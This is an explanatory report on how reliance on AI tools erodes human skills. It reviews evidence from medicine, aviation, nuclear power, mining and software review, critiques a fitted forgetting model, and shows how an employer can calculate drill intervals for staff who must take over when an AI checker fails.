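People also misjudge how well they can work alone because they go by what they do with help, and their managers might make the same mistake. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI, then alone again. Those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute in the last round, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. They had chosen whether to ask, so the AI may not have caused the gap. But people who used the AI had higher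 output in the middle round than in the last, while the others had lower output. Productivity on a job done with AI is therefore a poor measure of how ready someone is to do it without AI.

Changing the tool may prevent some of these losses. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made people aware of how much thinking they were leaving to the AI. People who received the feedback scored close to the no-AI group on the unaided test, but no better. This is encouraging for training, but the experiment did not follow anyone through months of work.

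### Experienced workers and outages

Outside colonoscopy, much of the evidence on experienced workers is opinion. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 professional writers. Those who saw AI mainly as a collaborator reported higher productivity but did less to maintain their skills than those who saw it as a rival. The survey did not test their writing, and Varanasi and colleagues acknowledge that people may not notice their skills slipping. In a Boston Consulting Group survey cited in *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026), about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, though they could have been seeing any of the three effects.

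An AI outage takes the tool away from experienced people without warning, in the middle of real work, which makes it a useful test of unaided performance. But Gan and Gan point out that whatever caused the outage may also have made the work harder. An outage during a surge in demand, for example, leaves people with more cases than usual and less time for each. A company could avoid this problem by switching the tool off at random times and comparing those hours with ordinary ones, but it would learn only how well people cope without the tool. To find out whether they had lost skill, it would also need their scores from before they had the tool.

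### Forgetting rates fitted to AI use

Park and colleagues have tried to turn results like these into rates of forgetting. Their model follows a person's capability, H, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of work delegated to the machine, D:

change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which happens only on the share of work people still do themselves. The second is forgetting, which happens at a rate β on the share they delegate. Park and colleagues estimated β from one result in each of four fields.

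| Field | Loss they assumed | Over | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.02 per week |
| Finding one's way with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.01 per month |
| Flying | 38% | about 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The paper describes the rates as spanning a factor of about 25, from 0.002 to 0.047, and takes this as a sign that some skills last much longer than others. But that factor comes from dividing the mathematics rate, which is per session, by the pilots' rate, which is per month. If the mathematics sessions were a week apart, their rate would be about 100 times the pilots'. Another of the rates, 0.02 a week, is about 0.087 a month, which is 43 times the pilots' rate.

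Putting the rates in the same units would not rescue them. When people delegate everything, D is 1, the learning term disappears, and the model reduces to exponential forgetting:

β = −ln(1 − loss) ÷ time

For colonoscopy, that gives −ln(0.79) ÷ 12 = 0.02. The same formula reproduces the other three rates. So the published values are what one would get by assuming no unaided work in any of the four fields. But the Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations unaided. With D at 0.5, β would have to be at least 0.04 a week, twice the published figure, to produce the same fall.

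The losses are not comparable either. The 17 percent in mathematics is a gap between two groups of learners, so it measures what students failed to learn. The 21 percent in colonoscopy is a fall in the share of patients with a detected adenoma, which changes in patients, workload or effort could have caused. The GPS figure comes from a correlation between how much people used GPS and how their spatial memory changed. In flying, 38 percent of pilots failed a set of tasks. Park and colleagues treat this as a 38 percent loss of capability, assuming that nearly all of the pilots would once have passed, but a pass rate can fall much further than average performance.

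The data also can't show whether forgetting follows this curve or any other, because there is only one result per field. Park and colleagues concede that such a fit has no degrees of freedom, meaning that a rate can always be chosen to match the result. For a stricter test, they fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as the measure of delegation, and found a close fit. But those scores come from the international PISA tests, which assess a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so they can't show whether individuals forgot what they had learned.

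An employer who used these rates would get very different refresher schedules. If a refresher is due when capability has fallen by 10 percent, it would be due after about five weeks at the colonoscopy rate and after more than four years at the pilots' rate. The employer can't tell from the model which rate is closer to the one for reviewing code.

In the model's simulations, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more capability than the baseline. That result depends on the fitted rates and on invented settings for how quickly people delegate. And if the fall in Poland was real deskilling, as the model assumes, it happened to doctors who were doing more than 40 percent of their work unaided.

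### What is missing for a drill schedule

To set a practice interval, an employer needs to know how performance changes over time and with the amount of unaided practice people keep. Almost none of these studies varied the amount of unaided practice. The Polish and Japanese doctors worked unaided on a large share of their cases, and the Norwegians used AI throughout one phase and not at all in the next. No study assigned some doctors to one unaided day a week and others to one a month.

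Follow-up is also weak. Most of the experiments on learners tested people the same day or within a week or so, and the Polish study has a single average for three months. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff three times over six months, but there was no comparison group, the participants changed between rounds, and they could use ChatGPT on the test problems. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions a study of people checking claims over several weeks. Their accuracy on new items right after using AI declined over that time, and their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, did not detectably improve. Measuring both helps distinguish reduced effort after using AI, which should lower only the score after AI use, from lost skill, which should lower both.

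Gan and Gan propose a better design for workplaces. A company would give a checking tool to its teams in random order, so that some teams would have had it for months while others did not have it yet. Seasonal effects and changes in the work that affect everyone could then not explain differences between the teams. A second random assignment would give some teams extra training, to test whether replacing the lost practice prevents the decline. This would still compare only one amount of practice with none, so a company that wanted to know how often people need to practice would have to test several amounts.

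If detection rates were like those in Poland, researchers would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies per group at each test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of six percentage points. A study comparing four amounts of practice at four dates would therefore need about 13,000, and more to allow for differences between doctors.

Software is an easier place to start because researchers can plant faults and know exactly which ones a reviewer missed. But measuring a decline in skill still takes many items. Gan and Gan use a score called d′ squared to measure a checker's ability to tell faulty work from clean work. They calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean items estimates this score only to within about 0.8, while the decline in their worked example is 0.37 per period. Reducing the uncertainty to the size of that decline would take nearly five times as many items, or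 almost 1,000. No reviewer could check that many in one sitting, and spreading them over weeks would give the reviewer practice. Researchers would therefore have to pool results across many reviewers and test different people at each date.

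## What existing practice rules require and what they rest on

Regulators had to set practice requirements without waiting for studies like these. Aviation and nuclear power regulators use recency rules, which bar people from a job unless they have done it a set number of times within a recent period. Coal mining regulators require regular drills. Whole industries follow these rules, so they are good evidence of what employers can manage, but they are much weaker evidence of how often people need to practise, because regulators don't explain most of the numbers.

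| Skill | Required frequency | Practice or proficiency? | Evidence given for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking off and landing a US airliner | Three times in 90 days | Practice; proficiency only after a lapse | None in the rule |
| Running a US power reactor | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Practice | None in the rule |
| Handling a US power reactor's controls and emergencies | A test every year | Proficiency | None in the rule |
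| Running a reactor under the new US rules | Each plant proposes its own; an exam at least every two years | Both | None in the rule |
| Putting on breathing apparatus in a US coal mine | Once a quarter | Practice, with a trainer judging success | Studies of skill loss, one of them after about 90 days |
| Returning to nursing in Texas | A threshold of four years away | Time away | An unpublished study from 1994 |
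| Overseeing high-risk AI in the European Union | None | Competence, with no method of checking it | No number to support |

Regulations seldom include the reasons for their numbers, so a rule that cites no evidence may still have been based on some. But the resuscitation guidelines and the NATO review of military refresher training didn't find a firm basis for a single interval.

### Airline pilots

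The US airline rule, *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR (the online federal regulations), requires a pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. The pilot can make them in an approved simulator. FLYING's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* reports that relief pilots on international flights have always routinely used the simulator to become current on landings again, and that many domestic pilots had to do the same during the pandemic.

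An airline pilot who does not meet the recency rule must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, and one landing must follow an instrument approach down to the lowest limit the airline may use. The check pilot must then certify that the pilot is proficient, and can require extra manoeuvres first. Pilots who stay within the rule face no such test under it, and can meet its landing requirement with three uneventful landings in good weather, though they must also pass separate regular checks.

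The airline rule also doesn't specify how much of the flying a pilot must do by hand. It lacks the wording in the eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*, a similar rule for smaller commercial operators, which counts only takeoffs and landings that the pilot made as "sole manipulator of the flight controls." Airline pilots generally can't use the autopilot below 500 feet after takeoff, so every real takeoff includes some hand-flying, but it may last only a few seconds.

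The American minimum of three landings in 90 days also looks low compared with the simulator results. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck and Hoermann's tests averaged about seven landings in 90 days, and the long-haul captains about ten. Both groups still flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots, perhaps partly because the aircraft were different. The rule is better suited to identifying pilots who have hardly landed at all than to keeping every pilot precise without automation.

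#### The 2016 audit

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA did not know whether airlines had done so and had no method for determining how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but nobody had industry-wide data to confirm it.

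The auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random. Only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Training did not fill the gap, as none of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. One pilot who conducted official evaluations said that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can during a graded check, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A pilot can therefore pass a proficiency test without showing that they can fly by hand, so testing people is better than counting their practice only if the examiner makes them work without the aid.

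The audit also describes a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that tested 30 experienced airline pilots on basic instruments. Eighty percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. On a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4, the group averaged 3.2 on takeoffs and 2.4 on holding patterns, where an aircraft circles while waiting to land. The pilots may well have described their habits accurately, but they probably did much of that hand flying with a flight director, which they did not have in the test.

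A predictable test can also overstate readiness. In a 2013 NASA study that the auditors cite, pilots faced abnormal events both as scripted by airlines for much of their training and in less predictable conditions. The study concluded that responses practised in training may not carry over well to real flights.

The FAA replied that its 2013 training rule already required more manual flying. Airlines had until 2019 to add simulator exercises that included hand-flown arrivals and departures and the loss of reliable airspeed, which Casner's 747 pilots had struggled with. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the exercises would give pilots enough practice, and left its recommendation open.

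### Reactor operators

Under the eCFR's *Licenses*, an operator at a nuclear power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty, including a full tour of the plant and the required shift handovers. Every operator must also pass an operating test each year and written exams as part of a retraining programme that lasts no more than two years.

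An operator who works regularly knows what state the plant is in and which equipment is out of service, but an uneventful shift provides no practice at handling an emergency. The regulations therefore list 27 operations and faults for operators to practise where they apply to the plant, on a simulator if necessary. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including starting up the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power, and the other 15 every two years.

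The two-year list includes failed nuclear instruments and malfunctions of an automatic control system. These faults are the most like the failure of an AI tool, because the operator has to notice that a normally reliable system is wrong. Experienced pilots diagnosed faulty instruments poorly, so two years looks like a long gap between practice sessions. However, a plant can replace the standard list with its own training programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it, so actual intervals may be shorter.

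Counting by calendar quarter also permits long absences. An operator who worked five 12-hour shifts in the first week of January and five more in the last week of June would meet the requirement in both quarters, despite a gap of more than five months. The airline rule avoids this by counting back 90 days from the day of the flight.

Operators of reactors that don't generate power, such as research reactors, need only four hours of practice a quarter, one-fourteenth of what operators at power stations need. This is probably because their plants are simpler or less dangerous, rather than because they forget more slowly.

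#### A rule without a number

A newer US rule drops the fixed number of shifts. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* says the framework is optional, covers a wider range of reactor designs, and took effect on 29 April 2026. Under the eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, each plant writes a programme to ensure its operators do the job often enough to stay proficient. The programme must also set out how lapsed operators will regain proficiency, and the NRC must approve the programme.

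This fits the evidence on skill decay better than a single number does, because the rate of loss varies so much between tasks. It also makes approval harder, because the NRC needs data on how operators perform after different amounts of practice to judge whether 20 hours a quarter is enough at a particular plant. Most of the research lacks such data.

Good testing could make up for that, and an operator who fails the new exam must stop work until he has completed any necessary retraining and passed a retake. But the rule requires the exam only every 24 months, while operators under the older rules take an operating test every year. A plant that chose too long an interval might not discover the mistake for two years.

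### Escape drills in coal mines

The coal-mining rule has the most explicit evidence behind it. Miners rely on a self-contained self-rescuer, a breathing device that produces oxygen, to escape through smoke or toxic gas. When the US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) issued its evacuation rule in 2006, it cited research from the early 1990s on how quickly miners forget how to put the device on. In one study, the proficiency rate had dropped about 80 percent about 90 days after training.

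The rule requires every miner to take part in a drill each quarter, and this requirement was still in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations in February 2026. According to a 2008 copy from the Department of Labor, the miner has to open the device, activate it, insert the mouthpiece and put on the nose clip. An earlier version of the rule let miners mime inserting the mouthpiece while explaining how to do it, but MSHA doubted that this taught them to do it properly.

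The 80 percent drop is a strong argument for frequent practice. It is a poor argument for practising once a quarter. If every miner could put on the device at the end of training, only about 20 percent could still do so when the next drill came round. Assuming exponential forgetting, half of them would have lost the skill after:

90 × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.2) = 39 days

The real curve may have a different shape. Repeated drills should slow the loss of skill, so the gap between the first and second drills is probably the most dangerous. On this evidence, new miners should have their second drill within weeks of the first.

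MSHA chose the quarterly schedule partly for convenience. Its temporary standard had required training every 90 days, and mine operators asked for more flexibility to fit training around shifts and absences. Under the final rule, a miner who trains on 1 January can wait almost four months, until the end of April, to train again. MSHA argued that the looser schedule would make it easier to include everyone. Accepting a longer gap is reasonable if miners would otherwise miss drills, like the many Sudbury nurses who dropped out of monthly practice, but that reason is unrelated to how fast the skill fades.

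The content of the drills is more impressive than their timing. Each quarter's drill must start from a different emergency, so in a year miners prepare for a fire, an explosion, a gas inundation and a flood. The drills also alternate between the two escape routes. Once a year, miners put on the device in real or simulated smoke and breathe through a training unit that reproduces its heat and resistance. MSHA was concerned that miners had taken off working devices because breathing became difficult and they thought the devices had failed. One miner who had trained in smoke called it "the single most enlightening experience of my 35 years underground," which suggests that ordinary work had not taught him what using the device would be like.

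The eCFR's *Mine emergency and self-rescuer training* requires instruction only once a year at underground mines that produce metals and other minerals. Miners there presumably forget at much the same rate as coal miners, but the two industries differ in their hazards and equipment, so neither interval should be read as a measurement of skill decay.

### Health workers returning to practice

Recency rules in health care usually govern career breaks. In *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, Main and Anderson (2023) looked for research to support the standards for Australia's 16 regulated health professions. They found 12 relevant publications from 2015 onwards, mostly about doctors and nurses. These showed no consensus on how long someone can be away from practice before a regulator should assess their competence.

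They also looked for evidence that people need a minimum number of hours of practice, and found only one reference to such evidence. The Texas Board of Nursing had adopted a four-year threshold after a 1994 study found that nurses who returned after longer breaks were more likely to make errors that led to disciplinary action. The study was never published, and it measured time away rather than hours worked. Even if its finding is right, it can't show whether a nurse needs 50 or 500 hours of practice a year.

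Without such data, regulators can turn to expert opinion. In a survey of experts on military nursing, most agreed that nurses should take a return-to-practice programme after 18 months away from clinical work, and agreement was stronger for absences of two years. The survey is a useful record of professional judgment, but the experts may have been repeating the conventions they trained under.

Assessing people when they return gives a more direct answer. In an American study that Main and Anderson describe, 62 doctors took an assessment before going back to practice. Fifteen were ready with little or no further education, 43 needed a structured course, and four needed to go back into residency, the supervised training that follows medical school. Older doctors and those who had been away longer did worse. These doctors had entered a return-to-practice programme, so they may not be typical.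 Still, a rule based only on time away would have treated people with very different needs alike.

Many professionals return to practice without any assessment. After the pandemic stopped routine cataract surgery in Britain for eight months, only one in nine surgeons in a survey had a formal plan for resuming, and 29 percent reported difficulties when they operated again. Surgical trainees often take a year or more away for research. Gawad, Allen and Fowler (2019), in *Decay of Competence with Extended Research Absences During Residency Training*, found no standard process for returning them to clinical work, and some institutions moved them up a year as if they had been in clinical training throughout. The five studies they found all relied on trainees' or teachers' impressions of which skills had faded, so the actual loss was unknown.

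Main and Anderson suggest letting people return to simpler work first and take on complex work after an assessment on the job. This is a good way to manage a planned return, but it doesn't help someone who has to take over from a failed machine, because the machine may fail on a hard case.

### Oversight of AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human overseers to be competent but doesn't require them to practise. As Gan and Gan explain, Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to take account of people's tendency to defer to a machine. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't specify how those people should stay competent while the AI does the routine work, or how to check that they could manage without it.

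An employer left to decide for itself may choose too little practice. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation that weighs the cost of keeping its staff skilled against the cost of errors. With the best AI checker, the organisation stopped routine practice. It caught 99.3 percent of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5 percent when the checker first failed. With the weakest checker, it kept up some practice and caught 75 percent at the first failure. Keeping enough skill to catch at least half the errors in any outage would have raised the cost of using the best checker by about 15 percent. The figures depend on invented settings, but the incentive is realistic, because managers find it harder to justify paying people to work without a tool when the tool works well.

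Copying the airline rule would not solve this. If a company required each programmer to review 50 software changes a quarter, its staff could meet the target without doing any unaided work. Singh and colleagues report that by 2026 AI generated about three-quarters of new code at Google, with engineers approving it. Engineers at such a company could approve a very large number of changes in a year without checking any of them unaided.

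#### Measures in workplaces

Some institutions have gone further than the law requires. Singh and colleagues list four measures: settings where people work without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before a person gets access to AI, staged access, and a requirement to commit to a judgment before consulting the AI. The oil company Shell applies a version of the last one by requiring early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

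There is little evidence yet that any of these measures preserves skill, and they address different problems. Requiring a minimum number of unaided cases before access makes sure that beginners learn the job. The experiments on students and programmers suggest there is a real risk that they otherwise won't. But the requirement doesn't stop the skill from fading afterwards. A radiologist who read 500 scans unaided in her first year and none in the next five has still met it. Granting access in stages has the same weakness once the person reaches the final stage.

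Working in AI-free settings can keep people in practice if they do it often enough. But in the Polish colonoscopy study, detection fell even though doctors regularly worked unaided, so an employer that reserves some cases for unaided work also needs to measure how well people do them.

Committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's answer gives people practice on every case and lets them compare the two while they still remember their reasoning. It works best for tasks such as reading a scan, where a person can reach a conclusion in a minute or two. It is harder to apply to programming, because writing a solution first would lose most of the time the AI saves. Shell's approach takes less time, but framing a problem is only the first part of solving it, so people may not practise the rest.

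People may also put little thought into a first answer if they know the AI will soon give them a better one. An employer can check for this by recording first answers and later comparing them with the confirmed results. If the answers get worse over several months on cases of similar difficulty, the staff are either losing skill or making less effort, and a test with the AI switched off can help show which.

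## How to calculate a practice interval for people who back up AI

Neither the research nor the regulations supply an interval for people who back up AI, so an employer has to work one out from its own staff's results. The calculation takes six steps:

1. Name the task that people will have to do and the failure that will make them do it.
2. Set a performance floor, the lowest unaided performance that is acceptable when the failure happens.
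3. Test people soon after training, without the AI or a warm-up, and score the first attempt.
4. Test them again at two or more later dates and work out how fast the scores fall.
5. Choose an interval that keeps people above the floor until just before the next drill.
6. Lengthen or shorten the interval as drill results come in.

### The failure and the floor

The instruction "Take over if the AI fails" is too vague to test. An AI tool that reviews software changes might go offline, and then everyone would know and the work would be ordinary. It might also stop being useful because the software has changed, which would leave people with unfamiliar cases. Gan and Gan recommend testing people on the kind of case they would face after the failure. The employer also needs to know what help people would still have. If reviewers normally ask the same AI service to explain old code, they would lose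 that help in an outage too.

The skill floor depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company that only tries to keep its average costs down will give a rare outage little weight, however bad it would be. A floor applies whenever an outage happens, so the company doesn't need to estimate how often outages will happen, which its own records seldom show. The company also needs a limit on false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every fault by rejecting everything. If the company can safely stop releasing software until the tool comes back, it may need no fallback skill.

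### Measuring the loss

People's own estimates of how much they remember are too weak a basis for scheduling practice of an emergency skill, though they would be easier to collect than test results. Schendel and Hagman, in *On Sustaining Procedural Skills Over Prolonged Retention Intervals*, asked soldiers for such estimates and found them "suggestive but not definitive" as a guide to scheduling refreshers.

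One retest isn't enough to measure the rate of loss. People usually do worse on the first attempt after any break than on the last attempt of training, so a single retest mixes that early drop with the steady loss that follows. Two retests separate them:

weekly loss = (first retest score − second retest score) ÷ weeks between them

weeks until the floor = weeks to first retest + (first retest score − floor) ÷ weekly loss

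A test is also practice, so the employer should split the staff at random and test a different group at each date.

### A starting guess from the meta-analysis

Before it has any retests, an employer needs a rough idea of when to hold them. Tatel's straight lines provide one for physical skills:

months = (share of the gain people can lose × gain − starting loss) ÷ monthly loss

If people must keep three-quarters of their acquisition gain, they can lose a quarter of it. For the three kinds of score, that gives:

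accuracy: (0.25 × 1.49 − 0.25) ÷ 0.078 = 1.6 months

speed: (0.25 × 1.89 − 0.14) ÷ 0.063 = 5.3 months

mixed: (0.25 × 2.47 − 0.58) ÷ 0.062 = 0.6 months, or 18 days

The table sets these beside the times for keeping half the gain, as published in *Procedural skill retention and decay*.

| Measure | Keep half the gain | Keep three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.5 months | 1.6 months |
| Speed | 13 months | 5.3 months |
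| Mixed | 11 months | 18 days |

Raising the floor from half to three-quarters of the gain halves the loss an employer can allow, but it cuts the accuracy interval by about three-quarters, because the early drop uses up most of the smaller allowance. At the higher floor, people can lose 0.37 standard deviations of accuracy, and they have already lost 0.25 where the line starts. If they had to keep more than 83 percent of the gain, the line would give no interval. An employer with such a high floor would have to train people well beyond it or give them time to warm up.

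The 18-day practice interval for mixed scores means very little, because the starting loss of 0.58 has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.73. At 0.44 the practice interval would be almost three months, and at 0.73 people would already be below the floor when training ended.

These figures are starting guesses, because they come mostly from novices who had taken one course in a physical skill. They are also averages, so by the date the average reaches the floor, about half the people are already below it. Their best use is in choosing dates for the first retests, which should all fall well before the predicted date.

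### Lead time

A company might plan to retrain its people once the AI has failed. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill it would need in reserve. In their example, the job requires a capability of 1, people lose 10 percent of their capability each period, and retraining takes four periods to have any effect. People who start at exactly 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 while they wait. To have a capability of 1 in the last of those periods, they must start with more:

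starting capability = 1 ÷ 0.9³ = 1.372

More generally, the company divides the capability it needs by q^(L−1), where q is the share of capability that remains after each period and L is the number of periods before retraining takes effect.

Capability here is not the percentage of errors that people catch. It is based on d′, the score for checking ability that Gan and Gan use:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work rejected)

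The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. Capability is the square of d′, minus the 0.25 that people would score without special training. Catching half the errors while rejecting 5 percent of sound work requires a d′ of 1.645, which gives a capability of 2.46. To catch at least half the errors throughout the wait, a company needs people whose capability on the day the AI fails is 1.372 times that, or 3.37, which corresponds to catching about 60 percent of errors.

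The reserve can be smaller if the outage is short, if some training is already under way, or if doing the work by hand keeps people in practice. It has to be larger if trained staff are likely to leave.

### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

The same model shows why a company may let this reserve shrink even if it pays for every error that gets through. The table gives Gan and Gan's results for three AI checkers when an outage follows a long period without one. For each checker, the amount of practice is the one that minimises the company's total costs.

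| AI checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught 5 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% |

A skilled reviewer catches many errors that a weak checker misses, but adds almost nothing to the best checker on an ordinary day. With the best checker, practice therefore helps only during an outage. The company keeps just a little training, so when the checker fails, its staff do little better than people with no special training, who would catch 12.6 percent of errors.

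This can be a sensible choice on average. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the company with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors and the one with the weakest misses 15.0 percent. But during outages, the company with the best checker misses 41.3 percent and the one with the weakest misses 23.0 percent. A company that can't accept missing 41.3 percent has to set a floor and pay for the extra practice, because minimising its average costs won't result in that much practice.

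It can also make reviewers more suspicious during an outage. If they rejected 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent, the staff with the best checker would catch 50.6 percent of errors when that checker first failed, with no extra skill. They would also send back one sound change in five for more work, which may be bearable for a day.

These percentages come from invented settings, and the result doesn't apply to every tool. Some tools make expert judgment more valuable, which gives companies that use them more reason to keep their experts in practice.

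Singh and colleagues model the same decision but assume that a worker who is less productive than the AI contributes only when the AI fails. In their model, an employer whose workers can't leave reduces practice when the AI fails less often, but not when its work improves. In Gan and Gan's model, better AI work also reduces practice, because reviewers catch errors while the AI is running too, and a better AI leaves fewer to catch. Companies whose staff review AI output every day are closer to Gan and Gan's case.

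### An example with 24 software reviewers

Suppose a company has 24 engineers who approve software changes after an AI tool has reviewed them. The tool reviews 600 changes a day. If it goes down, the company will hold back everything except about 30 urgent changes, such as security fixes, and two engineers will review each of those without AI. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The company wants each pair to catch at least 84 percent of serious faults. If two engineers each catch 60 percent and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. But an engineer will often miss the same faults as their partner, so the company requires each to catch at least 65 percent. It also allows them to reject no more than 10 percent of sound changes.

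The test has 60 short changes, 30 of them with a planted fault, and lasts three hours. The engineers caught 40 percent of the faults before a refresher course and 80 percent after it. They can therefore lose 15 of the 40 points they gained, or 37.5 percent, before they reach the floor. The meta-analysis line for accuracy gives a first guess of when that will happen:

(0.375 × 1.49 − 0.25) ÷ 0.078 = 4.0 months

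The company checks sooner than that by retesting 12 engineers, chosen at random, after 4 weeks and the other 12 after 12 weeks. The first group catches 74 percent of the faults and the second catches 64 percent.

weekly loss = (74 − 64) ÷ 8 = 1.25 points

weeks until the floor = 4 + (74 − 65) ÷ 1.25 = 11.2

The engineers reach the floor in about 11 weeks instead of four months. An engineer who does badly in a drill needs about three weeks to get a place on a course and finish it, so the company has to subtract three weeks, which leaves a practice interval of eight weeks.

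Eight weeks is only a best estimate. Each group looked at 360 planted faults, so the 10-point difference could be off by about 7 points either way through chance alone. The true loss could be as low as 0.4 points a week or as high as 2.1, and at 2.1 the interval would be five weeks. If a missed fault could have serious consequences, the company should start at five weeks and lengthen the interval once it has more results.

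#### The engineers below the average

At eight weeks, the average engineer would catch 69 percent of faults. If engineers' abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points, about three in ten would be below the 65 percent floor. The company could pair them with stronger colleagues or drill them every four weeks.

It would first have to identify them, which takes more than one drill. A test with 30 faults measures one person's detection rate only to within about 17 percentage points either way. Combining several drills gives a much better estimate. *PACE* (2026) describes a training system for emergency call-takers that similarly uses each trainee's history to estimate how quickly they learn and forget between sessions.

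#### Adjusting the interval

The company expects an average of 69 percent at each eight-week drill. If the average is below 65 percent, it should switch to a five-week interval at once. If the average is above 74 percent two drills in a row, it can try ten weeks. Lengthening the interval should require more evidence than shortening it, because an unnecessary drill wastes a few hours and a lapsed skill may do much more harm. Most teams should eventually be able to lengthen the interval, since well-spaced refreshers slow later forgetting.

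The company should also compare these scores with the team's ordinary output to see whether output with AI is rising while unaided performance falls. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) describes this pattern.

### Drilling everyone or a small group

The company could drill all 24 engineers or have a few of them practice often. The table compares three plans, using the weekly loss from the example.

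| Plan | Sessions a year | Average score just before a drill |
|---|---|---|
| All 24, every three months | 96 | 63% |
| All 24, every eight weeks | 156 | 69% |
| Nine, every month | 108 | 74% |

Drilling everyone quarterly would let the average fall below the floor, but about the same number of sessions could keep nine engineers well above it.

The 30 urgent changes need 60 reviews, and an engineer can do about ten full reviews a day, so the work takes six people. The group has nine members because the company assumes a third of them will be away or busy. As *Human Resilience in the AI Era* points out, the person best able to help may be occupied elsewhere, and an outage that keeps reviewers busy may well bring other emergencies.

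Google's *Being On-Call*, a guide for the engineers who keep its services running, gives both a minimum and a maximum size for such a group. A team at a single site should have at least eight engineers, so that nobody spends more than 25% of their time on call. It should also be small enough for everyone to be on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who are out of touch with the system for long become overconfident or underconfident, and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. If two people are on call at a time in week-long shifts, each quarter has 26 shifts to fill, so the team can have at most 26 people if everyone is to have one shift, or 13 if everyone is to have two.

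The guide gives no measurements of skill loss to support "once or twice a quarter." A shift may also provide no practice, since Google expects most days to pass without an incident. Google therefore adds troubleshooting exercises called "Wheel of Misfortune" and an annual company-wide disaster drill.

A small group can handle an obvious outage, but it offers little protection when an AI tool keeps running and misses faults, because the other 15 engineers still approve the tool's work every day and are losing the skill they need to notice what it misses. If the company relies on them to catch the tool's mistakes, they need drills too, though perhaps shorter ones on the most dangerous kinds of fault.

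A company also loses skill when a specialist leaves. In the model by Singh and colleagues, an employer whose workers can't leave gives the most practice to the least skilled, who have the most to gain. When workers can leave, employers may favour the most skilled, because a job that builds valuable skills helps to attract them. To depend less on a few people, a company can add one or two people who have finished the full course to the group each quarter and rotate others out.

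### Staggered drills, written aids and unannounced tests

If all 24 engineers take their drill on the same day, they are all at their weakest eight weeks later, with an average of 69 percent. If three take it each week instead, the number of sessions is the same, but some engineers have always practiced recently, and the team's average stays at about 74 percent. Staggering also gives the company new results every week, so it can spot a decline early, and it can pair an engineer who has just had a drill with one who is due for the next. Staggering requires several sets of test cases, because people talk about what they found.

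#### Written aids

A good set of instructions can replace some practice. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) describes the User's Decision Aid, the Army's ten-question method, which gives a task 56 points if its instructions are excellent. That is more than for any other answer to the questions about instructions, steps and time limits. Very good instructions earn 25 points and marginally good ones earn 2. If the instructions are excellent, the user skips the questions about how many steps the task has and whether they come in a fixed order.

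But "excellent" means that a soldier can do the task correctly with the aid and no other help. An aid that lists what to do but not how to do it counts as marginally good, and most code review checklists are like this. "Check who has permission to do this" is a useful reminder, but it doesn't show an engineer where the permission check fails. The company can expect a written aid to help most with fixed procedures, such as switching off the AI tool or restoring the previous version of the software, while finding faults will still take practice.

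The method also gives a task 40 points if it has no time limit and zero if the limit is tight, and people under time pressure may not be able to read much. The company should therefore time its tests, let engineers use the aid during them, and keep a copy of the aid somewhere that doesn't depend on the failed system.

#### Unannounced tests

A few times a year, the company could hide the AI's findings from a reviewer for an hour without warning, since people can prepare for a test they expect but not for an outage. The tool would keep checking in the background so that someone could fix whatever the reviewer missed before the change went out. Anyone who plants faults in real work must keep a list of them and remove them afterwards.

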